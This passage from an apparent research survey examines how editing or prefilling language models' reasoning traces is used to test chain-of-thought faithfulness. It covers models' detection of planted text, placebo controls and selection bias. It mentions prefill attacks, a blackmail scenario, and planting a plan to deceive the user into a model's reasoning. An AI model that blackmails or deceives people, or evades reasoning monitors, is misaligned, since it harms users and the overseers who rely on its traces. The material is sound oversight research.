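The results are closer than they first appear because the two papers use different measures. Napa and colleagues report accuracy on an even mix of edited and untouched traces. The comparable figure for Wang and colleagues is the average of the share of planted texts flagged and the share of untouched texts accepted. With no false positives, flagging 35% gives (35 + 100) / 2 = 67.5%, and flagging 9% gives 54.5%. Both are above the 50% expected by chance, though the second is only slightly above it. More notably, Opus 4.5 was right whenever it called a text foreign.

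Part of the remaining difference comes from the models. The three open models in the preference experiment flagged almost none of the planted arguments. The researchers also had the arguments rewritten in absurd styles, and the table shows how often each model flagged the rewritten versions.

| Model | Weights | Pirate dialect | Shouting in capitals | Cute internet speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
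| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 93.2% | 88.2% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 55.3% | 55.5% | 84.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 36.7% | 19.5% | 91.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Open | 33.3% | 1.0% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 0.4% | 3.6% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-coder | Open | 0.1% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Open | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% |

DeepSeek V3 claimed more than 2,000 passages of pirate dialect as its own. The edits were obvious, so its failure to flag them probably has more to do with how it answers such questions than with how subtle the edits were.

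The planted arguments also opposed a stable preference, which gave the models an extra clue, whereas most of Napa and colleagues' edits didn't argue for a different answer. Formatting may have been another clue. Closed models don't accept prefilled text in their hidden reasoning, so Wang and colleagues put the planted reasoning in the visible reply, after a tag that marks the start of thinking. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged such text, it cited an unusual structure 97% of the time, mainly this tag. That may not be the real reason, since untouched replies printed in the paper contain the same tag. Even so, the 34% for planted reasoning may not apply to edits of hidden reasoning.

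How the question was asked had a large effect. In one comparison, Opus 4.5's accuracy on planted reasoning rose from 72% to 96% when it could reason before giving its verdict. It was less accurate when the question didn't mention prefill attacks. Warning the model before it continued raised resistance by 17 to 45 percentage points. Results obtained after a warning, including most of Napa and colleagues', are therefore weak evidence about ordinary faithfulness tests, in which the model gets no warning.

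A model can also disown text for reasons unrelated to who wrote it. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of transcripts in which an assistant had taken seriously harmful actions, but the researchers had no genuine transcripts of that kind for comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful coding sessions as well as other models'. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a coding session as their own if it had succeeded. A model that disowns a trace with a planted error may therefore be reacting only to the error.

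### Noticing without saying so

Models very rarely mention an edit unless someone asks. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant reply in existing conversations and had 14 models continue them. Fewer than 1% of each model's continuations mentioned tampering. In one conversation about coping with a Holocaust denier, the inserted reply was about a software tool called LangChain. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of an edit at 100% when asked, but when it was only told to continue, it returned to the original subject without mentioning the inserted reply.

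In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) changed the answers of 19 open models as the models wrote them. Whenever a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", and the model continued from there. Each model answered 100 factual questions with 100 different replacement words and the phrase "Mandela effect", meaning a shared false memory.

Cetoli measured how unexpected the next eight tokens were, using surprisal:

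Surprisal = −ln p(token | preceding text)

For all 19 models, average surprisal was 0.06 to 0.54 higher after a swap than in an untouched answer. A rise of 0.54 means the tokens were typically about 1.7 times less likely. This doesn't show that the models recognised interference, since any strange text can make the next words harder to predict.

How often a model remarked on the odd word did not track this measure. The model with the largest rise, gpt-oss-20b, remarked on it in 13% of its replies, while Qwen2.5-14B, with a rise of only 0.18, did so in 46%. Depending on the model, 62% to 97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the word, yet fewer than 0.1% of all replies stated that a word had been substituted. Models that tried to explain the word usually attributed it to a typo, a joke of their own or a mistake in the user's question. Qwen2.5-72B apologised with "My mistake!"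 after the program inserted "rowboat".

These explanations help explain why models don't mention edits even though von Recum and colleagues found that they expressed more doubt after most edits. The doubt is about whether a step is correct, not who wrote it. In ordinary use, nearly every mistake in a model's trace is its own, so it makes sense for the model to treat an odd step as its own error. It can then repair the step without suspecting an edit.

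Doubt is a problem for a test when a model doubts a planted error more than it would doubt the same error in its own writing. Doubt alone doesn't make the test invalid, since checking and correcting steps is part of normal reasoning. Asking the model about edits, or searching its trace for mentions of tampering, would miss most cases of this extra doubt.

An edit can also lower a model's accuracy without being recognisable. Paraphrasing lowered most models' maths accuracy in von Recum and colleagues' experiment, but the models Napa and colleagues tested almost never located a paraphrased step. Although the two studies used different models, the drop probably didn't happen because models recognised the paraphrase.

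### Limits on testing closed models

Companies that offer closed models often don't let outside researchers prefill the reasoning trace, so Napa and colleagues could test only open models, although they expect the leading closed ones to be better at detecting edits. Researchers often can't prefill even the visible reply. Wang and colleagues tried 75 combinations of models and providers, and only 23 reliably continued an unfinished sentence instead of starting a new reply.

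Most evidence about edited reasoning therefore comes from open models, but Claude models, which are closed, were among the most likely to flag planted text. Researchers can't assume that a closed model will overlook an edit because an open one did. A developer with full access could settle the question by running Napa and colleagues' test on its own model's hidden traces, with and without a warning.

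## Telling reliance on reasoning apart from reaction to strange text

An edit can distort a test even if the model doesn't recognise it. The model may keep its answer because it rejects the odd text, or change its answer because the text disrupts it. In either case, the result doesn't show how the model uses reasoning it wrote itself.

The main objection to testing models with edited reasoning is that a model may be reacting to strange text. A model that rejects the edited text looks less reliant on its trace than it is, while one that is disrupted by the text looks more reliant. A check that catches one of these effects can miss the other.

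### Uptake and dependence

Let uptake be the share of runs in which the model continues from the edited text as though it were true, and dependence the share of those runs in which the answer changes as a result. If nothing else changes the answer, then:

Share of changed answers = uptake × dependence

Suppose model A accepts 90% of planted errors, but its answer follows the error in only 30% of those runs. Model B accepts 30%, and its answer follows in 90% of those. Both score 0.27, the product of the two rates, even though model B's answer depends on the reasoning it accepts three times as often as model A's. That dependence is closer to what a faithfulness test is meant to measure, because in ordinary use a model mostly accepts what it has just written.

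Disruption adds a second term, for runs in which the model rejects the text and its answer changes anyway:

Share of changed answers = uptake × dependence + (1 − uptake) × disruption

If disruption is 0.2 for both models, A scores 0.29 and B scores 0.41. B now looks more reliant, but only because it rejects more text.

Estimating uptake separately requires reading what the model writes after the edit. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-OSS-20B in *Schrödinger's CoT*. They gave the model worked additions of two three-digit numbers, changed one number in the working and let it continue. People labelled 60 of the continuations, and a language model labelled all 3,072.

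| What the model did after the error | Human labels | Language model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Followed it to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Reasoned with it but gave the correct answer | 13.3% | 6.0% |
| Made up for it with an unnecessary extra step | 10.0% | 15.7% |

If uptake covers the second and third rows, it was 17% or 18%, depending on whether humans or a language model did the labelling, so the model clearly rejected most of the errors. Dependence is much less certain, at 20% (two runs out of ten) by the human labels and 66% by the language model's.

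Even with reliable labels, dividing the score by uptake doesn't fully solve the problem. A model may accept errors mainly on the questions that are hardest for it, where it also needs its reasoning most, so dependence in those runs would be higher than usual. An open correction is also hard to interpret. Kang and colleagues point out that the model may have actually checked the line, or may have already had the sum and corrected the line because it didn't lead to that sum.

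In *RFEval*, Han and colleagues planted whole arguments and found another sign that a model can adopt planted reasoning without relying on it for its answer. When a planted argument had an effect, most models changed both the conclusion of their reasoning and their final answer. The gpt-oss models and Magistral-Small more often changed the conclusion but kept the original answer.

### Subtracting a placebo

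A placebo edit should leave the correct answer unchanged, so any change it causes in the model's answers must come from the editing itself. For example, a researcher could replace "17 × 4 = 68" with "4 × 17 = 68". If a planted error changes 40% of answers and the placebo changes 25%, the content of the error accounts for the remaining 15 percentage points.

The subtraction assumes that the two edits are equally disruptive, which is doubtful here because the planted error is false and the placebo is true. If a false line would change 35% of answers merely by being odd, only 5 points would be left. An irrelevant false statement is a closer match for the planted error. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, give the example of calling bacon a vegetable instead of a meat in a trace for a question where the difference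 doesn't matter.

Subtraction also assumes that the two causes never affect the same answer, but the content alone might have changed some of the answers that the disturbance changed. If the two causes act independently, the share x of answers that the content would change by itself satisfies 0.25 + 0.75x = 0.40, so x is 20%. If the content would have changed every answer that the disturbance changed, x is 40%. So 15 points is the lowest value consistent with the data, provided the placebo is a fair match and the two causes don't cancel each other out.

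Subtracting a placebo's effect does not correct for rejection. If a model rejects 70% of planted errors, its score is still too low after the subtraction, and a model that ignores every edit will pass a placebo test perfectly. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) illustrates the risk with a model that reasons in its activations instead of in words, tested on 345 graph puzzles with edited premises. Late in training, the model's accuracy rose from 79.4% to 96.8% when the edit preserved the answer, and fell from 62.6% to 20.9% when the edit changed it. The rise alone could reflect either growing competence or a growing tendency to ignore the edits.

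Placebos are rare in work on reasoning traces, but *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows how much they can matter for edits to the prompt. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, while paraphrasing one sentence instead changed 14.1%. Without the paraphrase for comparison, the first figure would have looked like evidence of gender bias.

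They then repeated an earlier study of medical triage with two Llama models, comparing the effects of changing the patient's gender or writing style with the effects of paraphrasing. Only 5 of 120 statistical tests showed a larger effect than the paraphrase. Rerunning the unedited prompt would not have been a sufficient control, because it measures only the models' ordinary sampling variation. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had effects larger than that variation, but 12 of those 14 had effects no larger than that of a paraphrase.

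The amount of text changed matters too. Paraphrases that altered 5% of the tokens changed 6% of the answers on whether patients could manage at home, while those that altered 60% changed 14%. Yang and colleagues therefore match each paraphrase to the length of the edit it is compared with. For traces, the position should probably match as well, because it would be unfair to compare a placebo in a sensitive position with an error in an insensitive one. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes several ways of altering a single step, including deleting it, rewording it and replacing its activations with averages. Most alterations had no meaningful effect on whether the trace was enough to reach the answer. But where one kind of alteration strongly disturbed the activations at later steps, the others tended to do so too.

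A paraphrase that changes the meaning or omits doubts has a larger effect than a placebo should, so subtracting that effect removes too much.

Comparison with even a well-matched placebo can miss an effect if the researcher only counts changed answers. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether biographies described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the person's gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. But the model's probabilities shifted consistently, and making the person female cut the odds of "professor" by about 40%. The model usually gave one answer such a high probability that a shift of this size rarely changed the outcome.

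### Matching probability and using resampled text

If improbable text is the problem, one remedy is to choose a planted error and a placebo to which the model assigns equal probability at that point. Any remaining difference in their effects then can't come from one being less probable overall.

However, probability is a poor guide to how much an edit should matter. Le and colleagues had people rate edits from 0, for a change that shouldn't affect the answer, to 3, for one that clearly supports a different option. They also used GPT-2, a small and old language model, to measure how much each edit changed the text's average surprisal. For edits to reasoning traces, the correlation between the ratings and the change in surprisal was −0.28, mainly because of paraphrases, which are rated 0. A language model that saw the question and the rating rules reached a correlation of 0.89 with the human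 ratings. A researcher therefore has to match the placebo to the test edit on probability and separately judge how relevant each edit is to the answer.

In the blackmail scenario, sentences chosen with access to token probabilities still had less effect than resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that matching the model's distribution matters more than raw probability.

The most probable text is easy to confuse with typical text. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, yet it almost never occurs. Similarly, a sentence chosen for its high probability may be blander than what the model typically writes. For example, "But I'm not sure" fits almost anywhere, whereas a resampled sentence can respond to something specific. In one trace, the model had speculated that the executive's lover might have his passcode, and the resampled sentence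 was "However, that's speculative." In one continuation, the model then turned to writing to the board about strategic risks, although in another it moved on to the next email.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the resampled sentences may also have come from different positions. The result does show that an edit can pass a probability check without being equivalent to the model's own text.

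Comparing an edit directly with resampled text is a better check when possible. If a handwritten doubt and a resampled doubt have the same effect at the same position, the effect probably isn't due to the handwritten one's strangeness. If the resampled doubt has a larger effect, the handwritten test has understated how much such a thought matters. For an edit like "17 × 4 = 78", there may be nothing to compare, because resampling may not produce that error.

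### Where the changed answers go

If a model relies on the substitute reasoning, its changed answers should move to the value that reasoning leads to, rather than scatter as they would if the text had merely disrupted it. The planted error in 17 × 4 leads to a total of 418. Suppose 40% of all answers change, 22% to 418 and 18% to something else, and the placebo never produces 418. Then at least 22% of all answers changed because of the error's content, more than the 15% estimated by subtraction.

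This check largely rules out disruption, but it doesn't detect rejection or distinguish using the steps from copying a stated result. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested copying with the worked solutions that come with GSM8K. Errors in the last third of a solution cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B by 76 percentage points when the solution ended with a line such as "The answer is 24". When Garcia removed only that line, the same kind of error cut accuracy by 4 points.

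Garcia also kept the correct working and changed only the final line to a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases. Phi-4, with 14 billion, did so in 30% and Qwen2.5-32B in about 1%. So a small model can give the answer that an edited trace implies without using any of its steps. Reaching that answer is much stronger evidence of reliance on the reasoning if the researcher edits an early step and the model writes the rest itself, because the model then has to carry the error through the calculation.

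Garcia also recommends measuring accuracy with the question alone. If a model does equally well without the trace, an unchanged answer after an edit isn't informative, because the model could have worked out the answer from the question again. Equal accuracy is a reason to choose harder questions, but it doesn't show that the model ignores its trace.

### Doubt, length and the size of the edit

When a model rejects a line, the text often shows it. The model may write "wait", redo the calculation and take longer to finish. Researchers can count expressions of doubt and measure the length of the continuation, both after the error and after a placebo. If both figures are much higher after the error, an unchanged answer probably means that the model corrected the error. If they are similar, the model probably did not reject the error openly, but it may still have corrected it silently.

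The comparison needs a control because any disturbance can change how often a model expresses doubt. *VERS* (2026) presents a method that describes a model's activations in words, lets a researcher edit the description, and converts the edit into a change to the activations. The table shows how often the next paragraph began with doubt after such a change, in traces that had reached the correct answer.

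| Added to the activations | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before a "Wait" paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit towards doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit towards continuing | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Before ordinary paragraphs, the edit towards continuing seems to reduce doubt slightly, but the random vector reduces it just as much, so the edit's meaning explains none of the drop. Before "Wait" paragraphs, the edit's effect is about 20 points larger than the random vector's. These tests deliberately used a small change because larger ones suppressed doubt even in the control edits, so the comparison could not have isolated the effect of the edit's meaning.

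Varying the size of an edit is useful for the same reason. If the content causes the effect, answers should change more often as the edit lends more support to another answer. If editing alone causes it, irrelevant edits should change about as many answers as relevant ones.

Le and colleagues applied their 0-to-3 scale to an existing collection of reasoning traces with planted errors, which covers four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of multiple-choice questions. Each edit replaced one step with a mistaken version and left the others unchanged. More than half of the edited traces scored 0 or 1 in every question set, and for most models fewer than a tenth scored 3. In one trace about wearing sandals in snow, the edited step described the snow as warm and sticky, but the next line still said that the wearer's feet would get cold and wet. Earlier work had treated an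 unchanged answer after any of these edits as a sign that the model didn't rely on its reasoning, although many of the edits gave the model little reason to change its answer.

Le and colleagues summarise each model by the share of answers that change at strength 3, minus the share that change at strength 0 as a placebo correction. Edits of strength 0 rarely changed an answer, so disruption was a small problem for these models. The corrected figures still varied widely. On sports questions, they ranged from 23.2 points for Mistral-7B to 96.0 for Llama-3.2-3B. The highest figures are less certain because few edits were rated 3, and the judge sometimes gave a 3 to edits that people would have rated 2.

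A larger numerical error can be easier for a model to reject, even when it is no more relevant to the answer. A researcher might change 68 to 69, then to 78, then to 6,800. All three errors bear on the answer in the same way, but the last is absurd. If the share of answers that follow the error falls as the number becomes less plausible, the model is probably rejecting the larger errors, and the result for 69 is the best guide to how it treats figures it wrote itself.

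### Scoring only the correct traces

Many tests include only questions that the model answers correctly, because an edit's harm is easier to see when the original answer was correct. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (October 2026) shows that this choice can bias the result even when the edit works as intended.

The experiment used arithmetic tasks in which each result feeds into later ones. It gave a model up to three versions of each task: the original, one that changed an intermediate value and stated the new value as given, and a placebo that reworded the task without changing its meaning. Both edits were made to the task rather than to the model's recorded trace. The placebo was used to check that the tasks worked as intended, but the paper doesn't report placebo results for individual models, so readers can't use them to correct each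 model's score.

The table shows how often each model gave the answer implied by the changed value.

| Model | Tasks | Accuracy on the original | Followed the change, all tasks | Followed the change, correct originals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% |

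All four models look more faithful when only their correct answers count, although the difference is statistically significant only for GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The size of the bias follows from a simple identity:

Bias = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

A is 1 if the model follows the change and 0 otherwise, and C is 1 if it got the original task right. For GLM-5.3, both were 1 in 299 of the 1,000 tasks. The covariance is 0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515 = 0.038, and dividing by 0.515 gives a bias of 0.074, or 7.4 percentage points. When a task had fewer operations, it was often easier both to follow the change and to get the original task right. Differences in the number of operations account for 42.8% of the bias, and the paper does not explain the rest.

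The bias may well go the other way for planted errors. In these tasks the instructions included the new value, so the model had no reason to correct it. But a planted error conflicts with the question, and a model is better at repairing it on questions it can solve. Correct answers would then be associated with more repair and fewer changed answers, so the covariance would be negative and a test restricted to correct traces would understate reliance. Von Recum and colleagues and Jia and Mu both selected for correct answers, so the high recovery rates they found may not hold for questions that the models often get wrong.

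The identity applies to any filter. If a researcher tries to exclude rejection by dropping every run in which the model expressed doubt, C marks the runs that remain. Dropping runs this way changes the average whenever doubt is correlated with changed answers, as it almost certainly is. It's safer to report the score for all runs alongside the filtered score.

### Edits that change the mechanism

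All these checks compare text and answers. Kang and colleagues also examined the model's internals for evidence that an edit changes how the model uses its trace.

When researchers changed a number in a line of working, GPT-OSS-20B's next result matched the changed number in 39.3% of cases on average. At the second addition in the trace, the step they studied most closely, the figure was 21.1%. They then recorded the model's attention patterns, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token, from 20 other additions with no errors and imposed them on the edited problems. The next result now matched the changed number 73.3% of the time. When they imposed patterns from 20 additions that contained an error, the figure was 14.7%, so imposing recorded attention patterns can't by itself explain the rise.

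The model apparently detects that something is wrong and relies less on the edited number. An experiment on individual layers fits this account. Inserting the activations for the changed number usually changed the result in layers 5 to 19, but not in earlier or later layers. The model may still be able to avoid relying on the number if the change comes early, and may have already computed the result if it comes late.

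This is the most direct evidence that a text edit can understate how much a model uses its ordinary reasoning. The true figure may not be 73.3%, though. Combining a wrong number with attention from an error-free run also puts the model in a state it never reaches by itself, and forcing it to attend to a number may make it copy more than usual. The evidence comes mainly from one kind of sum in one model, and most of the other steps showed the pattern less clearly.

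*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) compares runs with and without a reasoning trace instead of changing numbers or operators in the trace, on the grounds that such changes may interfere with the reasoning mechanism itself. This avoids adding false statements to the trace, but answering without any written reasoning may also be unusual for the model.

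Researchers who study image classifiers have long faced the same problem. To find out which pixels a classifier uses, they blanked out the ones that seemed important and measured the loss of accuracy. But a classifier may do badly on a partly blank image simply because it has never seen one. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues instead retrained the network on the altered images before measuring its accuracy. Retraining makes the altered images familiar, but it also produces a different model, which may have learned to use other pixels. Roger's paraphrasing experiment has the same strength and weakness, since each copy of the model had learned from the kind of trace it then wrote. In 2021, Hase and colleagues objected that explanation methods that delete words from a text also give models unfamiliar inputs, and proposed training models on inputs with missing words.

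Activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations to see what they do, involves a similar choice between random noise and activations from another ordinary input. Han and colleagues had probes that could read which candidate a model was about to name. In an exploratory test, they replaced the activations just before the name. Random noise of matching size changed almost nothing (0.3% of cases), while activations from a different candidate's mention often changed the name that came next. A researcher who tried only noise would have concluded that those activations didn't matter. The eventual answer changed in only 0.5% of the swapped cases, close to the 0.3% without intervention, although the test was not designed to prove that there was no effect.

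Kang and colleagues connect their results to two more findings from this field. When researchers disable one component of a network, others can take over its function, so the component looks unimportant. An intervention can also activate a normally dormant pathway, so a component looks important when it isn't. These effects correspond closely to rejection and disruption in a reasoning trace.

### When off-policy text is the right choice

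Off-policy edits can test content that a model hardly ever writes, which resampling can't do. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model would carry out a plan to deceive its user if the plan appeared in its reasoning. If the model writes such a plan once in a million traces, waiting for a natural example is impractical, so someone has to write one. The test may understate how likely the model would be to carry out a plan it had formed itself, but there is often no other way to get evidence.

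Sometimes researchers want to measure the reaction to strange text itself. Von Recum and colleagues asked whether reasoning models stay accurate when someone interferes with their traces, which matters in practice when one model continues another's work or an attacker can alter stored reasoning. For someone running such a system, models A and B are equivalent, because 27% of planted errors change the answer in both. It matters little whether the other 73% do no harm because the model rejects the error or because its answer doesn't depend on it.

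A test of ordinary reliance can't replace a test of whether a model follows a trace against conflicting evidence. In the experiment with altered evidence, Li and colleagues found that they couldn't tell from how much a trace helped a model whether the model would do this.

Off-policy edits can also support a limited conclusion about reliance. If a planted error in an early step changes most answers to the exact value it implies, the model can evidently carry a written result through to its answer, despite any tendency to reject odd text. A small effect is much weaker evidence about reliance, because the model may have rejected the edited text. Even a large effect shows only what the model can do with a trace, since a false sentence can mislead a model that would have answered correctly without any reasoning.
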